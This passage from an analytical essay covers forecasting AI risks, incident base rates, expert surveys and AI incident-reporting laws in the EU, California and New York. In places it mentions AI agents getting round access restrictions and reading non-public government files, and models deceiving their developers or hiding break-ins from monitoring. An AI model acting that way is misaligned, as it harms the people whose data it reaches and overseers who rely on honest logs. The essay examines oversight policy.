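|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $26 billion | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $42 billion | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $86 billion | $46 billion | $70 billion |

By 2031 even the rapid-progress forecast is below the trend. The experts may be right, since the trend rests on only three years of data and no loss can grow by 27% a year forever. But simple trends are hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored 38 short-run questions from its 2022 tournament and found that individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions favored that rule because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

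When a new capability would make the old base rate useless, forecasters can estimate the risk with and without it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza. Testers can check whether AI has that capability long before anyone can check the epidemic forecast.

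### How little an empty record proves

For an AI catastrophe, the count of past events is zero. Suppose that the chance of one is *p* every year and that the years are independent. The chance of *n* quiet years in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so long a quiet run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For all but the shortest records, this is close to 3/*n*:

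| Years without a catastrophe | 3/*n* | Exact upper bound on the yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 53% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with a yearly chance of about 26%. This figure isn't an estimate of the danger, because we would also expect such a record if the chance were one in a million. Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional way to get a single estimate, adds one imaginary year with a catastrophe and one without, which gives 1/12, or about 8%. But the rule assumes that every chance from 0% to 100% was equally likely before we looked at the record, and few people would accept that about a catastrophe. With so short a record, the estimate depends mostly on what one believed beforehand.

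The bound also depends on the chance staying constant. If the expected number of catastrophes instead doubles every year, each year carries slightly more risk than all the earlier years put together, and ten years without a catastrophe can't rule out a 95% chance of one in the eleventh. Doubling the number of times people use the models each year would have this effect even if the models became no more dangerous. If safeguards are improving faster than use is growing, the constant-chance bound is too high.

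Counting uses instead of years gives a much larger sample, but the uses may not be independent, because copies of one model share the same flaws. If a flaw appears only under conditions that haven't arisen yet, a million safe conversations are weak evidence about what will happen when those conditions arise.

### Minor accidents and near misses

A forecaster with no catastrophes to count can look at smaller events. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, claimed that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers drew the numbers as a pyramid, and many concluded that reducing the minor accidents at the bottom would reduce the major ones in proportion.

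Later researchers couldn't find the files behind Heinrich's ratio. The bigger problem is that people often forgot it applied only to similar accidents. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers after a tower overfilled with fuel. An independent panel found that BP had treated a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe, but preventing slips and falls doesn't stop a tower from overfilling. Barnett and Wang (2000) found that US airlines with more non-fatal incidents in the 1990s had, if anything, slightly lower passenger death rates, which may be because careful airlines report more incidents.

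A near miss can still be an excellent warning of a particular accident. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood its clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

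NASA has run aviation's best-known collection of near misses, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report mistakes in confidence, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them promptly. Analysts use the reports to send out alerts about specific hazards, such as a confusing chart, and to study how crews make errors. Because reporting is voluntary, NASA warns users not to infer how common a problem is from the number of reports, so the system is not a way to calculate accident rates.

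### What AI agents' harmless failures imply

The agent incidents of 2026 included many failures with little or no known harm. A formula from Srivastava and Sah helps show what such failures are evidence of:

expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that a failure causes harm × average size of the harm

Suppose a company records 300 cases in which an agent got around a restriction, none of them harmful. By the rule for empty records, up to 1% of such failures could cause harm. If agents fail in this way 10,000 times the following year, the record is compatible with up to about 100 harmful cases. Giving agents access to payments or hospital systems could raise the share of failures that cause harm, even if agents failed no more often. Harmless failures, however many are recorded, also don't show how severe a harmful one would be.

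Srivastava and Sah argue that the chance of a failure causing harm equals the chance that the system carries out a faulty action before anyone stops it. This assumes that every such action does harm. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police appears to contradict that, since Claude submitted it and nobody is known to have been harmed. Still, a company can measure, before a disaster, how often and how quickly people stop faulty actions.

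Their own example shows how one disaster can produce a bad base rate. In 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost $440 million in 45 minutes. They set that loss equal to the chance of failure × 0.9 × $500 million, and conclude that the chance of failure was about 98%. But the formula needs the average loss over all the firm's software releases, and $440 million is the loss from a single day. That day's loss would have been the same even if only one release in a thousand failed like this.

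Harmless failures are most informative when the same behaviour could also cause serious harm. For example, an agent that gets round an access block to read government statistics may well do the same at a bank. But an invented legal citation is very little evidence about whether AI will help someone make a pathogen.

### What 272 experts expected by 2030

When there are few past cases, researchers often ask experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 people from 37 countries who work on AI risk. The MIT-led team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey had three rounds, from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

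The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity only of those they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over five years, from negligible to catastrophic. If organisations and governments added no new measures against AI risks, the experts on average gave at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm for 18 of the 24. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

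| Risk | Catastrophe, no new measures | 95% interval | Catastrophe, with "pragmatic" measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The scale has ten areas of harm, and its top level, "catastrophic", includes outcomes that are hardly equivalent: more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial loss, "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" and a total surveillance state. The scale also describes a $100 billion loss as "economic collapse", although it is about a thousandth of the world's yearly output. An expert who added up losses over five years could reach that figure without imagining any single disaster. Even on the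 slow-progress forecasts above, reported losses from internet crime, with or without AI, would total more than $100 billion by 2029.

The percentages are averages, which a minority of high estimates can pull up. If four experts in five say 3% and the fifth says 60%, the average is about 14%, even though most of the panel thinks 10% is far too high. The intervals in the table show the uncertainty about the average, and individual opinions vary more widely than those intervals. Saeri and colleagues report that most experts' expected harm was around the middle of the scale, but that they "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe.

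That disagreement remained after three rounds of discussion, though some experts changed their minds on other questions. One raised the rating of AI users' vulnerability to privacy risks to the highest level because users can't control what happens to their data. The researchers pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged. They also set a threshold for consensus on vulnerability and responsibility, but not on severity.

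The risks overlap, so their probabilities should not be combined as if they were independent. An AI-designed bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and one event could cause several kinds of harm. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, on the project's own website, states that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, which makes the estimates sound like measurements.

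### Why panels disagree

The selection of experts may have raised these estimates. The team can track responses for 826 people whom it invited directly or participants nominated, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other respondents came through professional networks or put themselves forward. People who choose to work on AI's harms and take the time to rate them may be more worried than others who know as much about AI.

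Other surveys show how much the choice of respondents can matter. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from more than a decade earlier that asked four groups of specialists the same question about the long-run effects of human-level AI. On average, the two groups with a theoretical focus put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18% and 24%, while the two more technical groups put it at 6% and 8%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that attendees at a Harvard event on the subject put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at around 50% before it began. Among 1,321 AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, the median was 5% and the average was 16.2%, so a panel that publishes averages will look more alarmed than one that publishes medians.

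An open-ended survey question can understate how many researchers worry about extinction. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam analysed 3,718 researchers' answers to "What worries you most about AI?" About 3% named existential risk, 7% jobs and 11% malicious use. Karanam sees these results as a corrective to stories about extinction. But a researcher who thinks extinction is 10% likely may still name a more immediate worry, and Karanam counted worries about controlling AI separately, at another 4%.

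The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey is closer in date and subject to the MIT-led study by Saeri and colleagues. Respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly 16% by that date. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave each of four risks a higher probability than that, over a slightly shorter period and with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. Their study also counted lost privacy and damaged democracy, which may explain some of the difference, as may differences in averaging and in how participants were selected.

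The median expert in the same survey put the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore be about how fast AI will improve. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated that speed. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But the participants who were most accurate on short-run questions held no distinctive view of long-run risk, so their accuracy doesn't show which long-run forecasts to believe.

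Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's forum post announcing the MIT-led study (2026), asked how different the answers would be if the questions covered catastrophes from any cause, not only AI. If the answers were about the same, AI might merely be present in disasters that would have happened anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about both. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance that a catastrophe from any cause will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 10% chance that AI will cause such a catastrophe. Without this comparison, it is hard to know how much of the forecast risk is due to AI.

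### Job loss: the fear and the figures

Job loss is one of the few widespread fears about AI that we can already check against outcomes. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

The findings published in 2026 are milder and more mixed than people feared. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University reported in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though their paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving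 youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

The Canadian comparison matters because things other than AI, such as a weak economy, can reduce hiring. Suppose youth hiring falls by 15% in exposed jobs and by 12% in the rest. At most about three points of the 15% fall would be specific to exposed jobs, but someone who looked only at those jobs might blame AI for all of it. The Stanford gap is a relative difference in employment, not a count of lost jobs. If employment in exposed jobs stayed flat while employment among the peers grew by 23%, the gap would be 19% even if no one was dismissed.

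So the fear seems partly right about who would be affected first, but so far wrong about the scale. The French results suggest that the harm may come through jobs that employers never offer. An applicant who would have been hired in 2021 has lost no job and may never suspect AI, so this harm would not appear in a tracker or a survey of people who have lost their jobs, and researchers can see it only by comparing groups.

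In the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025), 1% of service firms in the region said they had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months, down from 10% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of service firms using AI rose from 25% to 40%. A forecaster who used the 2024 layoff figure as a base rate would therefore have expected at least ten times as many firms to report layoffs as did.

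Thirteen percent of the firms expected to lay off workers because of AI in the next six months, thirteen times the share that had just done so. The bank can check that forecast by asking the same firms again six months later. It would need to match each firm's answers, because 13% of firms could lay off workers even if none of them had expected to. It would also need to ask how many people lost their jobs, because the percentage counts a firm that dismisses one worker the same as a firm that dismisses a thousand.

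Amodei's forecast runs to 2030. Two mild years don't refute it, just as ten years without a catastrophe don't rule one out when the risk is growing. They count against the faster versions of the forecast, and because he gave numbers and a date, unemployment figures will eventually show whether the slower ones were right.

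## What the law asks companies to report

AI companies often learn of a failure before journalists or victims do, and some laws now require them to tell a regulator. The value of these reports as evidence depends on which events companies must report. Regulators will receive reports only of experienced harm unless the law also covers dangerous events that hurt nobody, such as near misses and hazards.

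### Whether harm must come first

Under the EU's AI Act, it generally must. The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its online edition of the Act, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
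- an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This resembles the OECD's definition of an incident, but the Act has no reporting duty for what the OECD calls hazards. The clause on fundamental rights comes closest to such a duty, because a company can infringe someone's rights without causing them any measurable loss.

The Act is less strict about attribution. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report once it has established a causal link "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". If someone has died, a suspected link is enough. A provider may therefore have to report harm before it has proof that its system was the cause, but it doesn't have to report harm that hasn't happened yet.

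California's SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The texts, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, require a report in the same four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
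- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that companies must report before anyone is harmed. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

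Both laws covered more incidents when they were bills. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), New York's bill also covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". In California, late amendments limited the reporting of stolen model weights and loss of control to cases that result in death or bodily injury (*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). A developer whose model is stolen can now wait until someone is hurt to report the theft, and by then it may be too late to stop the thief from copying the model.

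| Law | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Does the public see the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Serious incident | Providers of high-risk systems | Authorities in the country where it occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" | No duty to publish |
| EU, Article 55 | Serious incident | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish |
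| California | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No, only anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No, only anonymised yearly summaries from 2028 |

In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

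The EU's two-day reporting deadline applies to widespread infringements, which include unlawful acts that are "likely to harm" people in several countries. But Article 73 mentions these infringements only when it sets that shorter deadline, so it isn't clear whether anticipated harm is enough to require a report.

The American laws deal with anticipated harm mainly through risk assessments. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must send the state summaries, every three months by default, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also publish summaries of such assessments for the models they release. The public can read these published summaries, but not the companies' reports of what their models have actually done.

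### When the European duties start

The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

It is less clear whether the duty to report incidents has been postponed along with the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 73, which contains the duty, is in a different chapter from those requirements, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the duty applies only to providers of high-risk systems. If the postponement covers the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, a provider could argue that it has nothing to report until those rules apply. The duty may therefore be formally in force for more than a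 year before it binds any provider.

The postponement shouldn't affect Article 55, which doesn't depend on the high-risk category. The article, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents. The Commission has published a template for these reports and made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

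The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance for high-risk systems by 2 August 2025. The Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September 2025, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says reporting should create "an early warning system". A report is normally due only after harm has occurred, so the warning may come early enough for later victims but not for the first. Providers may also disagree about which harms are serious enough to report, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) lists applying that threshold uniformly as a key difficulty.

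### A user's self-harm and a harmless break-in

Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm, and the user ends up in hospital. Article 73 probably wouldn't require a report, because a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, a category for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Article 55 would require a report if the chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk and the model contributed, even indirectly, to serious harm to the user's health. But the model's provider may not know about the case, especially if another company runs the chatbot.

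California and New York would probably not require a developer to report an injury caused by a chatbot's terrible advice. Neither law defines loss of control, but a developer whose chatbot gives terrible advice has not lost control of it in the ordinary sense. One injury is also not a catastrophe, and a thousand such injuries in separate incidents wouldn't be one either, because both laws count only the people hurt in a single incident.

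Suppose an AI agent gets past the access controls on a government website and reads files that aren't public but changes nothing, a milder version of the Medicare breach. Nobody has died and nothing has broken, so under either EU article the duty to report would depend on whether the agent infringed protections for fundamental rights. The company might have to report an infringement of data protection law if the agent read personal records, but it probably wouldn't have to report anything if the agent read only spending statistics.

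Under the American laws, this case could be reportable only if the agent deceived its developer. A break-in that the agent fully logged would not qualify, but one that it hid from the developer's monitoring might, if hiding it showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The developer judges this first, and outsiders may never learn that the question arose.

The number of reports under these laws will therefore be a poor measure of harm. California's first yearly summary could list no incidents even if chatbots had contributed to several suicides and agents had broken into dozens of websites.

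### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on US stock markets have a separate duty to disclose "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. They do so in public filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and can be liable for misleading statements. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed more than 30,000 filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though often in generic terms.

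Companies are much less forthcoming about harm that has occurred. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 incidents in the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found:

| Most specific disclosure | Incidents |
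|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Even the general language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. The few specific disclosures mostly concerned incidents that had cost the company a lot of money or led to formal legal action. Zillow, an online property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving business, Cruise.

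Chincholikar and Chawla checked whether they had missed any disclosures. When they extended the search to 24 months, the total for the first two rows stayed at seven. They also read every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents and found no missed disclosures.

The November 2026 study by Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of 1,901 incidents. It also compared company filings from before and after each incident. In 950 cases, the company disclosed the type of risk involved neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. In 845, the company disclosed it both times, but in 746 of those it either left the wording unchanged or changed it without adding anything about the risk. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

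Warnings have still become more common. In 2022, 68% of incidents involved a type of risk that the company had never disclosed. That share fell to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies have become better at disclosing anticipated harm, but not necessarily more open about experienced harm.

The two studies reach similar results, but they are not fully independent because both draw on the AI Incident Database. Some of its entries are near misses or unproven allegations, which a company might reasonably leave out. Neither study shows that companies broke the law. A misleading image in Google's search results, for example, may matter to the person it depicts but be trivial to an investor in Alphabet, Google's parent company.

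A general warning also takes little effort to write and gives a company some protection against claims that it misled investors, whereas admitting a particular failure may help someone sue. This protection has limits, because a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the risk of misuse of user data.

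### The case for wider reporting

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that computing power is a poor test of which systems need watching. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. When people run such a model on their own machines, its developer can't see what goes wrong. Matias and Zhang would therefore spread reporting across the companies that supply and deploy AI, and take account of a system's autonomy and the tools it can use.

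Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal by the Future Society, a non-profit, for a national database through which companies could report incidents and alert the government to emerging threats. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define material AI incidents, following the example of its 2023 rule on cyberattacks. Its examples include major outages and errors that require companies to compensate or otherwise help many customers. Disclosing these incidents would make more experienced harm public, but only harm that matters to investors.

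Some evidence from other industries suggests that wider reporting works. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator, which draws on at least ten reporting systems besides its main one. But people usually notice mining injuries and wildlife collisions. Wider reporting duties would be less effective for harms that nobody recognises, such as an unfair loan refusal, unless companies also had to look for them.

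### Burden, confidentiality and over-reporting

Companies object that they may have to notify several authorities while still working out what happened. Legislators have partly addressed this. The EU accepts an incomplete first report, and where other EU laws already impose equivalent duties, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights. California and New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead. But New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, and the law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), sees the RAISE Act as adding another distinct state standard.

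Companies may worry more about the consequences of a report than about the paperwork. Latham & Watkins warns in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* that reports often lead to further regulatory action, which may include a product recall. In New York, a large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, but only if the state finds out about the incident. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems in other industries try both to learn from failures and to hold companies responsible, because fear of punishment discourages voluntary reports. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes, whereas under the Commission's draft guidance one report is meant to serve both.

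Confidentiality is a stronger reason to withhold some details of an incident than to withhold the fact that it occurred. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) explain that investigators may need an agent's activity logs, including users' prompts, the agent's written reasoning and its browser history. Such logs can expose private information and might show other attackers what worked. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies keep the sensitive material and give it to investigators on request. A regulator could adopt this approach and still publish the date, the type of system and the harm. California and New York instead exempt individual reports from public records requests.

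Over-reporting is the main danger of extending these duties to near misses. If companies had to file a separate report whenever a model tried to get around a restriction, the few episodes that mattered could be hard to find among the tens of thousands that Axios described. Requiring more warnings can also make them less informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that after the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies disclosed cybersecurity risks regardless of their exposure, and the disclosures became less useful for predicting later breaches.

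Regulators could ask companies for individual reports of actual harm and of near misses that could easily have been severe, and for regular totals of everything else. A company might report that its agents had tried to bypass restrictions 40,000 times in 800 million tasks, or once in every 20,000. Regulators would then have the number of tasks, a measure of exposure that public trackers lack.

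## How to weigh the two kinds of evidence

Regulators who collect reports of harm have to compare them with tests, forecasts and surveys about harm that has not happened. Two hypothetical risks show why this is difficult. Risk A causes 10,000 documented cases a year, each with a loss of one unit, though the true number of cases could be anywhere from half to double that. Risk B has never happened but would cause a loss of 100 million units, and experts put its yearly probability between 0.01% and 1%.

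The expected loss from A is the number of cases times the loss in each. For B it is the probability times the loss:

| | Lowest expected loss per year | Highest expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Risk B | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

If A's count is right, the two risks have equal expected harm when B's annual probability is 0.01%. Anyone who accepts the experts' range should therefore rank B at least as high as A, unless A is more common than the record shows. But someone who thinks B has a one-in-a-million chance would expect only 100 units of harm from it a year. No record can settle which probability is right, because B would have to be absent for about 30,000 years before the 95% upper bound on its annual probability fell to 0.01%.

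### One list ranked by expected loss

The simplest method is to rank every risk by expected loss, so that a unit of loss counts the same whether it is documented or anticipated. The UK's National Risk Register comes fairly close to this. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials plot risks on a grid of likelihood and impact, usually over five years. The five likelihood bands run from below 0.2% to above 25%. B's probability over five years is between 0.05% and 4.9%, which spans three of these bands. Giving B a single position on the grid would therefore hide most of the disagreement.

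For each risk, officials assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario" rather than calculating expected loss. This is the worst plausible version of the risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes, and it must be based on background information such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. According to guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), this approach stops officials from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. The same rule would help people who compare typical AI fraud with the worst imaginable AI takeover.

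A single list also depends on the accuracy of its probabilities. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the experts judged all 24 AI risks to have more than a 5% chance each of causing a catastrophe over five years, even if organisations took pragmatic measures against them. On the UK grid, all 24 would fall in the top two likelihood bands. If "catastrophic" meant the same thing on both scales, they would also share the top impact band with a pandemic from an unknown pathogen. The list would then give an official with money to address only three of the risks little help in choosing between them.

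### Two lists with separate budgets

A government can avoid comparing A with B by giving each kind of harm its own list and budget. The UK keeps two lists, but it separates acute risks from long-term ones. The register covers acute risks, which are sudden events such as floods. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 long-term risks, including AI. Officials dropped the usual probability scores from this analysis because they considered them less effective for systemic, enduring problems. Each assessment describes the current evidence separately from possible futures, which helps readers keep experienced and anticipated harm apart.

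A sudden AI disaster fits neither list well. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) replied for the Cabinet Office that the existing register described AI as a chronic risk. The guide to the new edition, published in July, still describes it that way. Officials must show how chronic risks worsen acute ones, so AI can still affect, for example, the score for a cyberattack.

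Separate budgets protect A's victims from losing their funding whenever somebody revises a guess about B. But the split itself implies a probability. Suppose that the last million pounds spent on A prevents 500 units of loss, and the last million spent on B cuts its probability by a hundredth. The two are equally good value only if B's yearly probability is 0.05%:

0.05% × 100,000,000 × 1% = 500

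A government that is content with this split is acting as if it believed that figure, even if nobody ever wrote it down.

### A minimum standard of evidence

Regulators can also refuse to consider a risk until the evidence meets a certain standard. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) is its first yearly review of which AI uses the AI Act should ban or treat as high-risk. For a use to join the high-risk list, its risk must be "demonstrable and comparable" to that of uses already listed, and public concern alone is not enough. Officials sorted 3,791 entries in the OECD's monitor, covering January 2024 to May 2025. They set aside hypothetical risks, entries outside the Act's scope, and entries covered by other rules, and studied about 30% of the entries in more detail.

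This approach worked fairly well for a harm with many visible victims. The Commission found that the Act's bans did not cover AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. In July the Digital Omnibus added the two prohibitions mentioned in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, including a ban on "nudification" apps.

The approach is less reliable for harms that seldom make the news. The Commission said it left AI tools for independent learning off the high-risk list partly because it had found no incidents involving them, but a news-based monitor is unlikely to pick up a student who slowly stops thinking for herself. The newest entries were also almost a year old when the review appeared. In its public consultation, the Commission counted people as satisfied with the lists if they didn't comment on whether the lists needed changing.

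The law doesn't require such a strict filter. The criteria in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* include harm a system has already caused, "significant concerns" about the likelihood of harm, and how many people it could affect.

Under any fixed standard, a small change in the evidence can also reverse a decision. Under *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, analysts abstain when a range spans more than a factor of 100, which is exactly the width of B's range. If a regulator applied that rule to probabilities, one more expert with an estimate slightly below the current range could remove B from consideration.

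Medicine has a more flexible system, called GRADE, for panels that write treatment guidelines. Under the *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013), a panel rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of its recommendation. It lowers the certainty rating for flawed studies, inconsistent results, imprecision, publication bias, or evidence that is only indirectly relevant. Much of the evidence about AI would get a lower rating for these reasons. Trackers built from news reports have something like publication bias, and a break-in to a simulated network is indirect evidence about real ones.

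When certainty is low, a panel normally makes only a weak recommendation, and *Core GRADE 7* keeps that rule in "all but special circumstances". The handbook lists five exceptions, in which the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* (2025) gives the example of the World Health Organization strongly recommending the drug oseltamivir for avian influenza on indirect evidence from seasonal flu, because avian influenza kills many patients and there was no effective alternative. The possibility of catastrophic harm can also justify a strong recommendation against a treatment, such as testosterone for men with prostate cancer.

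For AI, GRADE's exceptions support opposite conclusions depending on what counts as the treatment. If the treatment is releasing a powerful model, a possible catastrophe is a reason not to release it. If the treatment is banning such models, its downsides may be certain and its benefit doubtful. Another exception allows a strong recommendation against a treatment in that situation, and the handbook's example is head-to-toe scans for cancer. A regulator therefore has to decide who bears the burden of proof before applying GRADE, and much of the dispute between Narayanan and Kapoor and people who want earlier action is about that decision.

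### Precaution for irreversible harms

Some people would relax the standard of evidence only for irreversible harms, but it is hard to decide which harms qualify. Under Article 7, the Commission must not regard any adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. That is reasonable from the victim's point of view, but it covers an unfair refusal of benefits as well as an engineered pandemic. To single out a few risks for special precaution, a regulator would need a narrower test, such as whether a society could recover and learn from the first occurrence.

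Precaution also needs a limit on cost. One way to set it is to calculate the break-even probability, above which a measure prevents more loss than it costs. Suppose that a safeguard halves B's probability and costs 1,000 units a year. Halving the probability of a 100-million-unit loss is worth 50 million units times that probability, so the break-even point is:

1,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 0.002%

Even the lowest expert estimate is five times that, so anyone who accepts the range can adopt the safeguard without settling B's exact probability. A ban that achieved the same reduction but cost 100,000 units would break even at a probability of 0.2%, which is well inside the disputed range.

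### What the three views would do

The table adds two measures that reduce A:

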